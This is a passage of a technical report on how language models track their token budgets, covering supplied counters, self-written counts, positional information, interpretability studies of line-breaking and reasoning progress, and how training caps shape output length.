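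Wen and colleagues compared using no markers with placing one every 50 tokens, every 250 tokens or at each eighth of the budget. Markers at each eighth gave the best accuracy, and markers every 250 tokens worked better than every 50. For a 10,000-token budget, these schemes insert 8, 40 and 200 extra tokens respectively, so more frequent updates did not help. They suggest that a model learns to pace itself more easily from fractions, and that frequent markers interrupt its reasoning. With markers, the gap between output length and the target also shrank faster during reinforcement learning.

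This is the most direct evidence that a counter helps beyond a budget stated in the prompt, though it comes from small models and mathematics problems. The gain in accuracy did not extend to the harder AIME 2024 problems with 10,000 tokens, where the fully trained small model scored 28.9 per cent, the same as the model it started from.

### Counts the model writes itself

Seed-OSS, a family of open models that ByteDance released in 2025, writes its own counts of thinking tokens used and remaining as it reasons. This is a middle case between a supplied counter and internal tracking. Once a count is in the text, the model can read it back like a line from the harness, but the network has to produce the number itself because no software does the counting.

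To write a new report, the model can add the number of tokens it has written since the last report to that report's figure, then subtract the total from the budget stated in the text. This is easier than counting from the beginning, but errors can build up. Suppose a model with a budget of 8,000 tokens writes a report every 1,000 tokens and counts each stretch 10 per cent short. After 7,000 tokens, it will report 6,300 used and 1,700 remaining, when only 1,000 remain. If the harness supplied a correct figure every 1,000 tokens, the model's error would never exceed 100 tokens.

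A model might also avoid counting between reports. If its training examples contained reports at regular intervals, it could learn to write 1,000, then 2,000, then 3,000, and to place each one where a report usually comes. The numbers would be right only if the reports were correctly spaced. The network would still have to time the reports, but it could do so using a rough estimate of how long a passage has gone on.

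A researcher can check such reports by running the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, over everything before each report and comparing the totals. There is reason to expect errors, because Liu and colleagues observe that models often underestimate the resources they use. However, they give no figures and their agents were not writing reports of this kind, so their observation doesn't show how accurate Seed-OSS is.

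### Where counters fail

Even a correct counter can update too late. The October 2025 version in Claude updates after tool calls, so the model gets no new figure during a long answer that uses no tools. In BudgetThinker, the gap between markers grows with the budget. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the last marker appears when 1,250 remain, and the model gets no further updates as it finishes, when precision matters most.

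More serious errors occur when software shortens the context. Anthropic recommends compaction, which summarizes earlier context, as the main way to manage long conversations, and it also offers tools that clear old tool results and reasoning. If a developer's own software summarizes the conversation between requests, the server that runs the task budget loses its record of how many tokens Claude has used. Anthropic therefore tells developers to include the remaining budget in the next request. If a developer forgets, a job that has used 90,000 of its 128,000 tokens will restart with a countdown of 128,000 instead of 38,000. Claude would have trouble detecting the error because most of the text it could have counted is gone.

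The opposite mistake is to subtract twice. If a developer lowers the remaining figure with each request while also resending the whole conversation, the countdown falls too fast and Claude wraps up while it still has budget left.

These deletions do less harm if every line of the counter gives a running total. Liu and colleagues' search agents keep only the most recent tool response, but Budget Tracker's latest line shows how much of the budget has been used and how much remains, so the agent doesn't need the older lines. Counts that a model writes itself are easier to lose. If they are in its reasoning and the software strips that reasoning, the model has to guess where to resume counting.

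Even an accurate and timely counter covers only the resource it counts, and a model that responds to it may use more of another. Lamb and colleagues' agents saved steps by making more app calls in each one, which helps under a step budget but saves no money if each call is charged for. With a limit of ten calls per tool, Budget Tracker raised the average cost of a web-search question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. The agent opened nearly twice as many pages and had to process their text.

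*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide for developers who run agents on Anthropic's platform, describes a spending limit for a whole session. The platform adds up the token cost of every thread in the session and pauses the work when the total reaches the limit. The developer can then raise or remove the limit. Unlike the task budget's countdown, this limit holds even if the model paces its work badly.

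## How a network counts what it has used without a counter

A network can work out from the text how much of its budget it has used, even when no software supplies a figure. The architecture provides part of the information, because a network needs the order of its tokens to read text. The network also has to turn that information into a count and act on it. The best evidence that a language model can learn to do this comes from a task unrelated to compute, deciding where to end a line of text.

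### Position without a label

Attention matches tokens by content regardless of their order, so designers usually add a positional encoding that marks each token's position. GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) added a learned vector for each position to the representation of the token there. Such a network effectively receives the number of tokens so far at every step. To get the length of its own answer, it only has to subtract the length of the prompt.

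Many newer models use a rotary encoding, or RoPE, which conveys less about position. It rotates the vectors that attention compares, so position affects the match between two tokens only through the distance between them. Token 3,000 carries no label with its number, but its distance from the first token would give the same information.

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) compared a model trained without positional encodings with one that used learned position vectors. Both had 1.3 billion weights and were trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 13.10 without an encoding and 13.05 with learned vectors. A probe could not detect any position information in the first layer of the model without an encoding. By the middle layers, the probe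 could estimate a token's position about as well as in the other model, though its estimates were less precise for tokens later in the text.

Haviv and colleagues also shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen token, and the model's average error in predicting that token rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model used the order of the tokens, but not that it used a count.

They conjectured that the information comes from causal attention, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Token 10 has ten tokens to draw on, and token 1,000 has a thousand. An attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own pattern of attention. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly and picks up a 1 from the first token and a 0 from every other. Its output at token t is the average:

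(1 + 0 + … + 0) / t = 1/t

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a transformer without positional encodings can compute 1/t. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) adds that this is weaker than what explicit position vectors allow. Neighbouring values of 1/t also become harder to tell apart as t grows. The value falls by 9 per cent between tokens 10 and 11, but by only 0.03 per cent between tokens 3,000 and 3,001, which may be why the probe's estimates became less precise.

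If every token can attend to the whole text, the average always covers the same number of tokens, so it no longer indicates a token's position. Haviv and colleagues checked this with a model that fills in missing words and attends in both directions. Its perplexity was 147 without a positional encoding, compared with about 4 for the same kind of model with one.

Even an untrained network can carry information about token position. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a causal transformer with random weights and no positional encoding. A probe could still recover positions from the network's activations, and the probe did better when the network had more layers.

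A probe that recovers the number of tokens used shows very little on its own. In *LARFT* (2026), for example, a probe estimated the length of a finished response from the activations at its last token, and it worked well even in shallow layers. The paper takes this as a sign that counting the current length is a fundamental, low-level feature, but an untrained network might well pass the same test.

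Newer work has asked how much position information survives in the designs that companies now use. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, examined three families of RoPE models and found traces of absolute position in their attention patterns. They identified two causes:

- A token's attention weights have to add up to one, so the network divides them by a total that includes more terms as the text gets longer.
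- The first token can attend only to itself, which makes it a fixed landmark for later tokens.

Both effects were concentrated in about the first 25 tokens, so this source alone would help little at token 3,000. A better count could exist elsewhere in the network, since Ruscio and colleagues measured attention patterns in texts of 256 tokens.

Some recent models, such as Kimi K3, combine local layers, which favour nearby text, with global layers that have no positional encoding. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) explains how the global layers can still distinguish nearby tokens from distant ones. If a local layer averages over the last 64 tokens, the averages for two neighbouring tokens share 63 of their 64 terms, while those for distant tokens share none. The global layers can therefore use the similarity between two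 tokens' averages to tell how far apart the tokens are.

These hybrids may lack information about absolute position, though. Dawes and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Puvvada and colleagues used probes to recover absolute position from models that had only global layers without position encodings, but could not recover it from hybrids. If that holds for large models, a hybrid would have to learn to count its tokens, because the count would not be available from the architecture.

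### Counting characters in a line

Emails, court rulings and source code often have a fixed line width. A person typing such a text can see the margin, but a language model receives only tokens, without character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku nevertheless puts line breaks in the right places. They removed the line breaks from prose passages and wrapped the text again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Nothing in the text stated the width, but by the third line Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

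In the main example, each line is limited to 50 characters. The first two lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the third so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", and the network has to work out whether it fits.

The network first estimates how many characters the current line contains. Five attention heads in the first layer compute most of this estimate. They multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by about four characters per token, then correct the result if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. If the tokenizer splits the third line, which has 42 characters, into nine tokens, the rough estimate is 36 and the correction has to add six.

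Each head covers a different stretch of the line. One head attends to the line break for about the first four tokens, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. The combined output of the five heads accounts for 93 per cent of the variation in the true count, and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 97 per cent.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the network represents the count with ten patterns of activation, called features, that respond to overlapping ranges, rather than with a single number that grows. One feature is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both are active at 50. Together, the ten features trace a twisting curve through six dimensions, and each point on the curve stands for a count. This shape can keep 150 counts distinct in a small space, whereas a straight line would have to be very long. The curve also lets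 the network compare two counts by rotating one against the other.

The network gets the limit from earlier lines. At each line break, it counts the characters since the previous break, which in the example gives 49 and then 47. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the network combines these lengths. It might use the longest line or a running average that favours recent ones. The limit in the example could be anything from 49 to 52, because the first line has 49 characters and would have had 53 with the next word.

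The network finds the space left on a line by comparing the count with the width. An attention head compares a query computed from the current token with keys computed from earlier tokens, and attends most to the tokens whose keys match best. Before this step, the vector for a count of 42 is most similar to the vector for a width of 42, and even that match is weak. Gurnee and colleagues identified "boundary heads" that rotate the vectors so that each count matches a slightly larger width almost perfectly. These heads attend strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

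The output of a single boundary head doesn't always show how many characters are left in a line. One head, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Haiku therefore uses several boundary heads tuned to different distances, and the sum of their outputs differs for each distance near the end of a line.

In the final step, late in the network, the activations represent both the space left on the line and the length of the word the model is about to write. The two estimates lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary scored a place that needed a line break higher than one that didn't in 91 per cent of such pairs.

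Gurnee and colleagues pair the example with another whose third line is a request for element 50, tin. The table lists, for both examples, the quantities used earlier for token budgets. Each word's length includes the space before it.

| Quantity | Next word "tin" | Next word "aluminum" |
|---|---|---|
| Characters used, u | 42 | 42 |
| Limit, B | 50 | 50 |
| Remaining, B − u | 8 | 8 |
| Required, R | 4 | 9 |
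| Slack, B − u − R | 4 | −1 |
| Correct continuation | the word | a line break |

In the second case, "Aluminum" is too long for the line by one character, or by two with the full stop after it. That margin is smaller than the typical error of probes of the early layers, which is five characters. The estimate gets more precise in later layers, and Haiku gave the line break a probability of 79 per cent.

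### Evidence that Haiku uses the count

In the broadest of three tests of the count, Gurnee and colleagues erased the part of Haiku's activations that represents it and compared the result with erasing a random part of the same size. Haiku's predictions became much worse only where the correct next token was a line break, so the network seems to use this part mainly for breaking lines.

A more precise test changed the count without changing the text. At the end of the unfinished third line, the researchers subtracted the average activations for 42 characters and added the average for another number. The probability of a line break changed with the substituted count, even when they made the change only within the six dimensions of the curve. The same kind of substitution worked on the estimate of the space left. This method, called steering, provides evidence that the model uses these quantities,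 which a probe can't provide.

In listings of code changes, some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend instead to the string "@@", which marks a place where a new count can sensibly start. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the length of the line, drew these heads away from the line break and disrupted the prediction.

The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the most likely token. A few, mostly symbols from programming, had a large effect. Strings that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to change the prediction more. This is good support for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers chose "@@" by looking at what the heads attend to.

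The study shows that a language model can learn to count how much of a limited resource it has used, infer the limit from context, and act on how much is left. No software supplies the count, and it never appears in the text. If the resource were tokens, this would meet this report's definition of internal compute tracking.

Models differ in how well they learn to break lines at a fixed width. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), T-Tech repeated part of the study with open models, on 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 XL put only 20 per cent of the line breaks in the right place, compared with 64 per cent for the much smaller Pythia-410m and 78 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. T-Tech suggests that training data matters more than size, since some models saw more text with fixed line widths.

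T-Tech's probes also recovered the count, usually from somewhat later layers than in Haiku, but the researchers did not intervene on the activations. They also used only one line width. If the limit is always 150 characters, a line with 100 used always has 50 left, so probing can't show whether the network represents the characters used or the characters left.

### From 150 characters to thousands of tokens

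The number of characters in a line doesn't measure the model's compute. The 42 characters in the example took about nine tokens, and 42 characters of unusual symbols might take several times as many. The count also restarts at every line break, so it doesn't show how long the model has been writing.

A network can infer the line width from earlier lines, but not the token cap B from earlier tokens. It could therefore apply its whole line-breaking method to tokens and still lack the value of B.

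A cap of 8,000 tokens is also more than 200 times as long as a 150-character line, which is about 35 tokens. The geometry may not extend even to somewhat longer lines. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealized spiral to a model's character counts. For counts from 20 to 300, the spiral accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. The model may represent larger counts in some other way, but the result is a reason not to assume that a counting mechanism works at any length.

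Training also gives the network far more feedback on line breaks than on token caps. Every wrapped document contains many breaks, and each one corrects a count that was slightly off. Ordinary text contains nothing comparable for token caps. Reinforcement learning with a length reward can supply a signal, but only once per answer, perhaps thousands of tokens after the count began to drift.

Tests that ask models to count explicitly suggest that they find it difficult. *TASE* (2025) asked models to count the tokens in a sentence and to write sentences of a given length. Average accuracy on both tasks fell sharply between short and moderate lengths, though one model avoided this drop at lengths of up to 250 words or tokens. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

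However, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the network has no count. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traced failures on a simple counting task to routing, where information inside the network did not reach the output properly. A model could therefore pace itself by a count it can't report, or have an adequate internal count and still write wrong figures in a counter like Seed-OSS's.

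### Clocks inside and outside the network

Researchers had found internal counting in a very different kind of system several years earlier. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained simulated agents to measure a span of time and reproduce it. The agents, built at DeepMind, watched a screen and acted by moving their gaze. A trial went as follows:

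1. The agent looked at a cross in the centre, and a target appeared elsewhere on the screen.
2. A red cue flashed, and after an interval of 10 to 100 frames a yellow cue flashed.
3. The agent had to wait for the same interval again and then look at the target. It earned a reward if its timing was close enough.

One type of agent had a recurrent network, which carries internal values from each frame to the next. It learned the task almost perfectly and also handled intervals that were not in its training. During the first interval, its gaze stayed near the centre while the activity of its internal units rose steadily, in effect counting up. After the yellow cue, the activity fell, in effect counting down, and returned to its starting level when the right amount of time had passed.

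The other type had a feedforward network, which carries nothing from one frame to the next, so its actions depended only on what was on the screen at that moment. It still learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately, by using the position of its gaze to track elapsed time. After the red cue, its gaze moved along a fixed path, so the later the yellow cue flashed, the further along the gaze was. From there, the gaze followed another path that reached the target at about the right moment.

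Deverett and colleagues could tell the two agents' methods apart because they recorded gaze and internal activity. From rewards alone, they could have learned only that both agents could reproduce an interval. The feedforward agent's timing also varied more, drifted towards the average at the shortest and longest intervals, and transferred less well to new intervals. These differences alone wouldn't identify its method, since a poor internal clock could produce the same errors.

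Moving the gaze partway through a trial would have been a stronger test, because it should disrupt the feedforward agent's timing but leave the recurrent agent's count mostly intact. Another option is to remove anything in the environment that could serve as a clock. *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) describes agents that had to mark every second, third, fourth or fifth frame of a video, including some that trained on a blank video.

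In another variant, Deverett and colleagues froze the recurrent part of the network at its random starting values and trained only the rest. This agent learned the task as well as the fully trained one. As with the untrained transformer, information about elapsed time was present before training, and the rest of the network only had to learn to use it.

A language model can track its progress in either way. A note about its budget that it writes and later rereads serves the same purpose as the gaze. Haiku's character count is internal, existing only in the activations. The recurrent agent carries its total forward even when the screen no longer shows what happened, but a transformer computes its count from the tokens in its context, so on long tasks it loses the total when compaction removes some of them.

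## Internal estimates of how much reasoning is left

A model that estimates how many more tokens it will use has to predict text it hasn't written yet, whereas counting the tokens it has already used requires only existing text. The prediction can't be exact, because decoding software usually picks each token partly at random.

There is good evidence that a model's activations contain some information about how much reasoning is left, and weaker evidence that this information affects when the model stops. There is hardly any evidence that the information represents a budget, meaning how much reasoning the model is allowed to do, rather than how long the model tends to reason about that kind of problem.

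### Progress as a fraction

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, define a model's progress after k tokens of reasoning as:

progress = k / (k + expected remaining length)

The expected remaining length is an average over all the ways the model might continue. Suppose a model has written 3,000 tokens, and half of its possible continuations take another 3,000 tokens while the other half take 9,000. The average is 6,000, so its estimated progress is one third. Its actual progress, known only once the run is over, is one half if the continuation was short and one quarter if it was long.

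To measure this spread, the researchers took 3,000 partial reasoning traces from each of three small models (0.6 to 4 billion weights) and had the model continue each trace eight times. The progress implied by a single continuation differed from the average for the same partial trace by 6.5 percentage points for Qwen3-0.6B, 5.9 for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. Even an ideal forecast of progress would be off by roughly these amounts.

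The remaining length can also be much larger than R, the compute that the task still requires. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model to find the first step at which the correct answer appeared in a reasoning trace. The answer typically appeared within the first third to half of the trace, so much of the later text may have been unnecessary. *AlphaOne* (2025) uses "reasoning progress" to mean how far the model has got with the problem, regardless of the number of tokens. By that definition, a model could be almost finished when it is only halfway through its text. The probes described below estimate what share of the text the model has generated.

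### What probes recover

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues collected one trace per model for each of about 25,000 mathematics questions, and trained their linear probes on traces of at most 16,000 tokens. The table shows how often probes of a middle layer correctly identified which tenth of a trace a token came from. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Model | Traces up to 16,000 tokens | Longer traces |
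|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% |

Many of the errors were small. The Qwen3-4B probe missed by an average of 1.1 parts on the shorter traces and 2.0 on the longer ones. Giving the probe additional activations from the end of the question did not consistently help.

A probe could get results like these from position alone. If no training trace exceeds 16,000 tokens, the 14,000th token must be in one of the last two parts of its trace. In a 28,000-token trace, the 14,000th token is only halfway through, so a probe that relied on position would place it much too late. The drop in accuracy on longer traces fits this explanation. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that their probes may partly reflect token position and expected length, and that the results aren't conclusive evidence that the models track their progress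 through the problem.

*How Much is Left?*, which argues that language models linearly encode their remaining output length, compares two probes that help separate these possibilities. The first estimates the number of tokens left from the current activations. The second estimates the total length from the activations at the end of the prompt, and the researchers subtract the exact number of tokens written so far. If the first probe is more accurate, the current activations must contain information beyond an initial forecast and a count. For example, the model may have found a shortcut that makes the rest of the solution shorter than expected.

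### Training models to report their progress

A model can't necessarily put into words what a probe finds in its activations, and when Lin and colleagues asked agents for estimates, the agents mostly guessed too low. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues therefore trained their three models to write progress reports. They split reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1 into segments and inserted the percentage completed after each one.

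Because the reports in this training data came at fairly regular intervals, a model could learn to continue a series such as 10, 20, 30 without taking into account its progress on the problem. To discourage this shortcut, the researchers trained a second version of each model with some of the earlier reports masked, or hidden. The chance of masking any given report rose gradually from zero to one half.

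The masked version of Qwen3-4B did best, with a mean absolute error of 16.1 percentage points on mathematics problems, compared with 23 for the version without masking. A model that always reported 50 per cent would miss by about 25 points on average if its reports were evenly spread through the trace. Qwen3-0.6B missed by 28 points even with masking, so it did no better than this constant guess.

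Masking seems to have made Qwen3-4B less dependent on its earlier reports. When the researchers deleted all previous reports before each new one, the masked version's error fell from 17.5 points to 16.7, while the unmasked version's error rose from 23.9 to 26.4. The models' estimates also sometimes decreased from one report to the next, which wouldn't happen if they were only continuing a rising series.

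The researchers then compared the reports with baselines that ignore the content of the reasoning. One baseline divides the number of tokens written so far by the average length of finished traces on the same benchmark. On mathematics, its error was about 24 points for the masked Qwen3-4B, so the model's reports contained information that position and typical length did not. But on a set of non-mathematical puzzles, dividing by the median length for each task gave an error of only 6 points, compared with 16 for the model's reports. These baselines serve only for comparison, because they use the lengths of finished traces, which a model can't know in advance. The puzzle traces must have been very regular in length, and the model solved fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzles.

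Randomness explains only a small part of the remaining error. Qwen3-4B's continuations varied by 2.7 points, while its best reports were off by 16 points, so a better forecast should be possible.

### Steering along a progress direction

A network might contain information about its progress without using it to decide when to stop. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, tested this with two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They found a vector, θ, whose product with the last layer's activations, h, predicted the fraction of the reasoning completed. They then changed the activations at each token while the model was reasoning:

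h′ = h + α · θ

A positive α raises the predicted progress. If the model stops when its internal estimate of progress is high enough, it should stop sooner.

The steered models stopped sooner. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the smaller model's average fell from about 500 tokens to under 350 with α at 100. In one example, steering cut the larger model's response from 1,872 tokens to 293. The model was finding the ninth Fibonacci number, and without steering it confirmed its answer in several ways.

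The next table shows how many of 420 competition problems the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, answered correctly, with the number of wrong answers in brackets. Software cut off its responses at the limit shown in each column.

| Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 36 (2) | 154 (2) | 278 (2) |
| Steering, α = 100 | 100 (6) | 201 (12) | 284 (12) |
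| Instruction to be concise | 53 (6) | 211 (3) | 316 (5) |
| Steering and instruction | 148 (12) | 256 (34) | 300 (37) |

Steering helped most when the token limit was tight. At 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, an instruction to be concise worked better than steering alone. Eisenstadt and colleagues argue that steering produces more correct answers without raising the error rate, but this is only roughly true at 512 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, steering raised the number of wrong answers from 2 to 12, and combining it with the instruction raised the number to 37. Steering probably removed some useful checks.

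These results show that θ affects length, but the network may not use θ as an estimate of progress. The last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token. Eisenstadt and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "hmm" tended to lower the predicted progress, while "right" and "so" tended to raise it. θ might therefore mostly separate words typical of early reasoning from words typical of late reasoning. Adding it would then favour concluding words and shorten the text, even if no earlier layer had estimated how much reasoning was left.

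Vectors that don't represent progress can also change the length of a model's reasoning. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) built a vector from a single example with a long and a short line of reasoning, and used it to lengthen or shorten a model's reasoning on GSM8K. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* identified a vector that controls switches between fast and slow thinking. The fact that a vector changes reasoning length is therefore weak evidence that it represents progress specifically.

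The vector seems to capture more than position. In one trace, the model solved a counting problem and then, at token 665, began solving it again by another method. The predicted progress dropped sharply at that point, whereas a count of tokens could only have risen. The model could have updated its forecast of how much reasoning was left, or the new attempt could resemble the start of a solution.

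### Forecasts made before reasoning begins

Before a model starts reasoning, its activations already contain information about how long the reasoning will be. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty and trained linear probes to predict the length of the reasoning from the activations just before it started. The correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 for models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. At the highest correlation they highlight, 0.84, the probe accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in length.

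A probe that reads the activations at the start of a run can predict only the typical reasoning length for a problem, because all runs on that problem start from the same activations. It can't predict which runs will be unusually long.

Sheng and colleagues then looked for a direction in the activations that controls length. They averaged the activations for each difficulty level and subtracted the average for the easiest level from each of the others. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, and their magnitudes grew with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens that the harder problems took.

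To test whether this direction affects behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of the average vector to the activations at every layer and every token. The table shows the mean number of reasoning tokens on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Multiple of −0.2 | No steering | Multiple of +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 (5.7%) | 6,998 (33.9%) | 8,380 (40.3%) |
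| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 (15.4%) | 6,366 (50.8%) | 5,137 (50.2%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 (17.4%) | 5,881 (55.8%) | 7,274 (54.3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48.4%) | 8,088 (60.6%) | 9,863 (55.9%) |

Subtracting the vector shortened every model's reasoning and lowered its accuracy. Adding it usually lengthened the reasoning, but the 14-billion-parameter model wrote less whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector. That model showed a similar pattern when generating code.

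The vector works partly by changing how likely the model is to produce the marker that ends its reasoning. Subtracting the vector made the marker more likely, and adding it made the marker less likely. When Sheng and colleagues rescaled the marker's score directly, the results were erratic, and at one setting the models ran on for thousands of tokens and answered almost nothing correctly. They conclude that the marker's score changes because of a plan the model makes in advance.

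Their evidence for a plan is incomplete because they applied the vector at every token. The result shows that the direction influences length during reasoning, but not that the activations before the first word determine how long the reasoning will be. They also derived the vector from differences in problem difficulty, so adding it may simply make the network process the problem as if it were harder.

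Later work shows that the length of the reasoning depends on how it opens as well as on the question. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) compared reasoning that started with "First" to reasoning that started with "Okay" and found that the lengths differed. Blocking attention to the opening word at selected later positions reduced the difference by 51 to 96 per cent across three models and two sets of problems, so the opening word can still affect the length well into the reasoning.

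This may also explain some of the steering results. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, the model's usual reasoning starts with "Okay" and takes 2,253 tokens, while the steered version starts with "First" and takes far fewer. Steering only after the first few words would show how much of the effect depends on the opening.

### Runs that do not finish

A model can also fall into a loop and never reach the end of its reasoning. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, tried to detect such runs early in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They gave the model 200 AIME problems and a limit of 10,000 tokens. It finished reasoning on 113 problems and got 96.5 per cent of those right. It was still reasoning at the limit on the other 87 and got 11.5 per cent of those right.

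The researchers ran the problems again and trained probes on the activations at nine points between the 50th and the 300th token. They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run that will finish than to a randomly chosen run that won't. The probes scored between 0.561 and 0.615, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A baseline that used only visible signs, such as repetition in the text and uncertainty about the next token, scored between 0.533 and 0.595.

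The probes' average advantage was 0.035. A gap at least that large would occur about 6 per cent of the time if the two methods were equally good, so the study doesn't firmly establish that the activations add anything.

Problem difficulty may explain most of what the probes detected. AIME problems tend to get harder through the exam. Oladri and colleagues note that a problem's number explains less than 19 per cent of the variation in whether a run finishes. The probes seem to explain even less. In the original run, the model finished 18 of the 59 problems from the last third of the exams and 95 of the other 141. A rule that predicts failure on those 59 problems and success on the rest would score about 0.66, higher than any of the probes.

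The decoding method may also have caused some of the loops. The software always picked the most likely next token, which DeepSeek advises against for these models because it can cause repetition.

### Expected length and budget

None of the main experiments above required a model to represent a budget. Sheng and colleagues, Eisenstadt and colleagues, and Oladri and colleagues enforced limits in software without mentioning them in their prompts. Without steering, Eisenstadt and colleagues' larger model completed its response on only 28 of the 420 problems under a 512-token cap. A model might have learned in training to expect a certain limit, but a probe for remaining length could not distinguish that expectation from a forecast of how long the problem will take.

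The forecast may not even measure difficulty very well. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that reasoning length correlated with maze complexity when the mazes were similar to those in training, but not when they were less familiar. The paper concludes that length depends on how far a problem is from the training data. A probe that predicts length could therefore be detecting how familiar a problem looks.

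An experiment could separate expected length from budget by varying the problem and the stated budget independently. The table shows invented figures for a model that has written 1,000 tokens.

| Problem and stated budget | Expected remaining length | Remaining budget |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8,000 tokens | 500 | 7,000 |
| Easy, 80,000 tokens | 500 | 79,000 |
| Hard, 8,000 tokens | 6,000 | 7,000 |
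| Hard, 80,000 tokens | 6,000 | 79,000 |

A representation of the remaining budget should change with the stated budget and stay the same when only the problem changes. A forecast of the reasoning's length should depend on the problem instead, and changing the stated budget should not affect it, at least while the budget is large enough for the whole solution.

L1-Exact would be a poor choice for this test because it was trained to aim for exactly the stated length, so its remaining length and remaining budget are nearly the same at every token. In a model that treats the budget as a ceiling, such as L1-Max, the two can differ widely because the model can finish an easy problem with most of its budget unused.

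Steering could then test whether the model uses the representation. If it does, lowering the represented budget from 7,000 to 3,000 tokens should shorten the reasoning on the hard problem, which needs 6,000 more, but have little effect on the easy one, which needs 500. A vector that makes the model briefer in general would shorten both. In the line-breaking study, the network represented the space left on a line separately from the length of the next word. Researchers would need to find a similar separation between the tokens left in the budget and the tokens the problem still needs.

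## Training caps absorbed into the weights

A cap used in training can shape a model's behavior even if the cap never appears in its context, because the cap affects which answers earn a reward. This can cause budget internalization, which Zavidnyi and colleagues diagnose when the trained model's output length and accuracy largely level off as the allowed budget rises above the training cap, while the original model keeps using more tokens and improving.

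### How a cap enters training

Their study used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models. It compares the reward, r, of each of the model's eight attempts at a problem with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An attempt can earn a reward only if it finishes within the cap. Suppose the cap is 8,000 tokens and the model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two finish with the right answer, one finishes with a wrong answer, and five are still running when the software stops them. The two correct attempts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the advantages are about +1.7 and −0.6. One of the five might have reached the right answer at 9,000 tokens, but it gets the same advantage as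 the wrong answer. If all eight attempts hit the cap, their rewards are equal and the problem doesn't change the weights.

The chance of a reward has two factors:

P(reward) = P(finishes within B) × P(correct, if it finishes)

A model trained under a length limit can finish more of its answers by writing less, without getting any better at mathematics. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run in which an 8K limit cut off about 40 per cent of answers at the start. The share of finished answers improved first, and their accuracy began to improve only after step 100. *PAEC* (2026) reports a milder case, in which about a tenth of answers were cut off at first, and describes the limit as a selection pressure against very long answers.

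### A limit the learner cannot see

Fixed time limits had already caused problems in other kinds of reinforcement learning. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and each further step there gives a reward of -1. In a ten-step episode, the agent's total reward is 1 if it jumps on the last step and -8 if it jumps on the first.

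An agent that should jump only on the last step, but observes only its current state, can't tell the last step from the first, so its best policy is never to jump. This problem is called state-aliasing, where situations that call for different actions look the same. A language model with an unstated cap has the same problem, since the text of a partial answer doesn't show how much budget is left.

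Pardo and colleagues point out that if the time limit never varies, an agent needs only the elapsed time, which it can measure from the start of the episode. A language model trained under one cap could likewise learn to use u alone to decide when to stop, without representing B.

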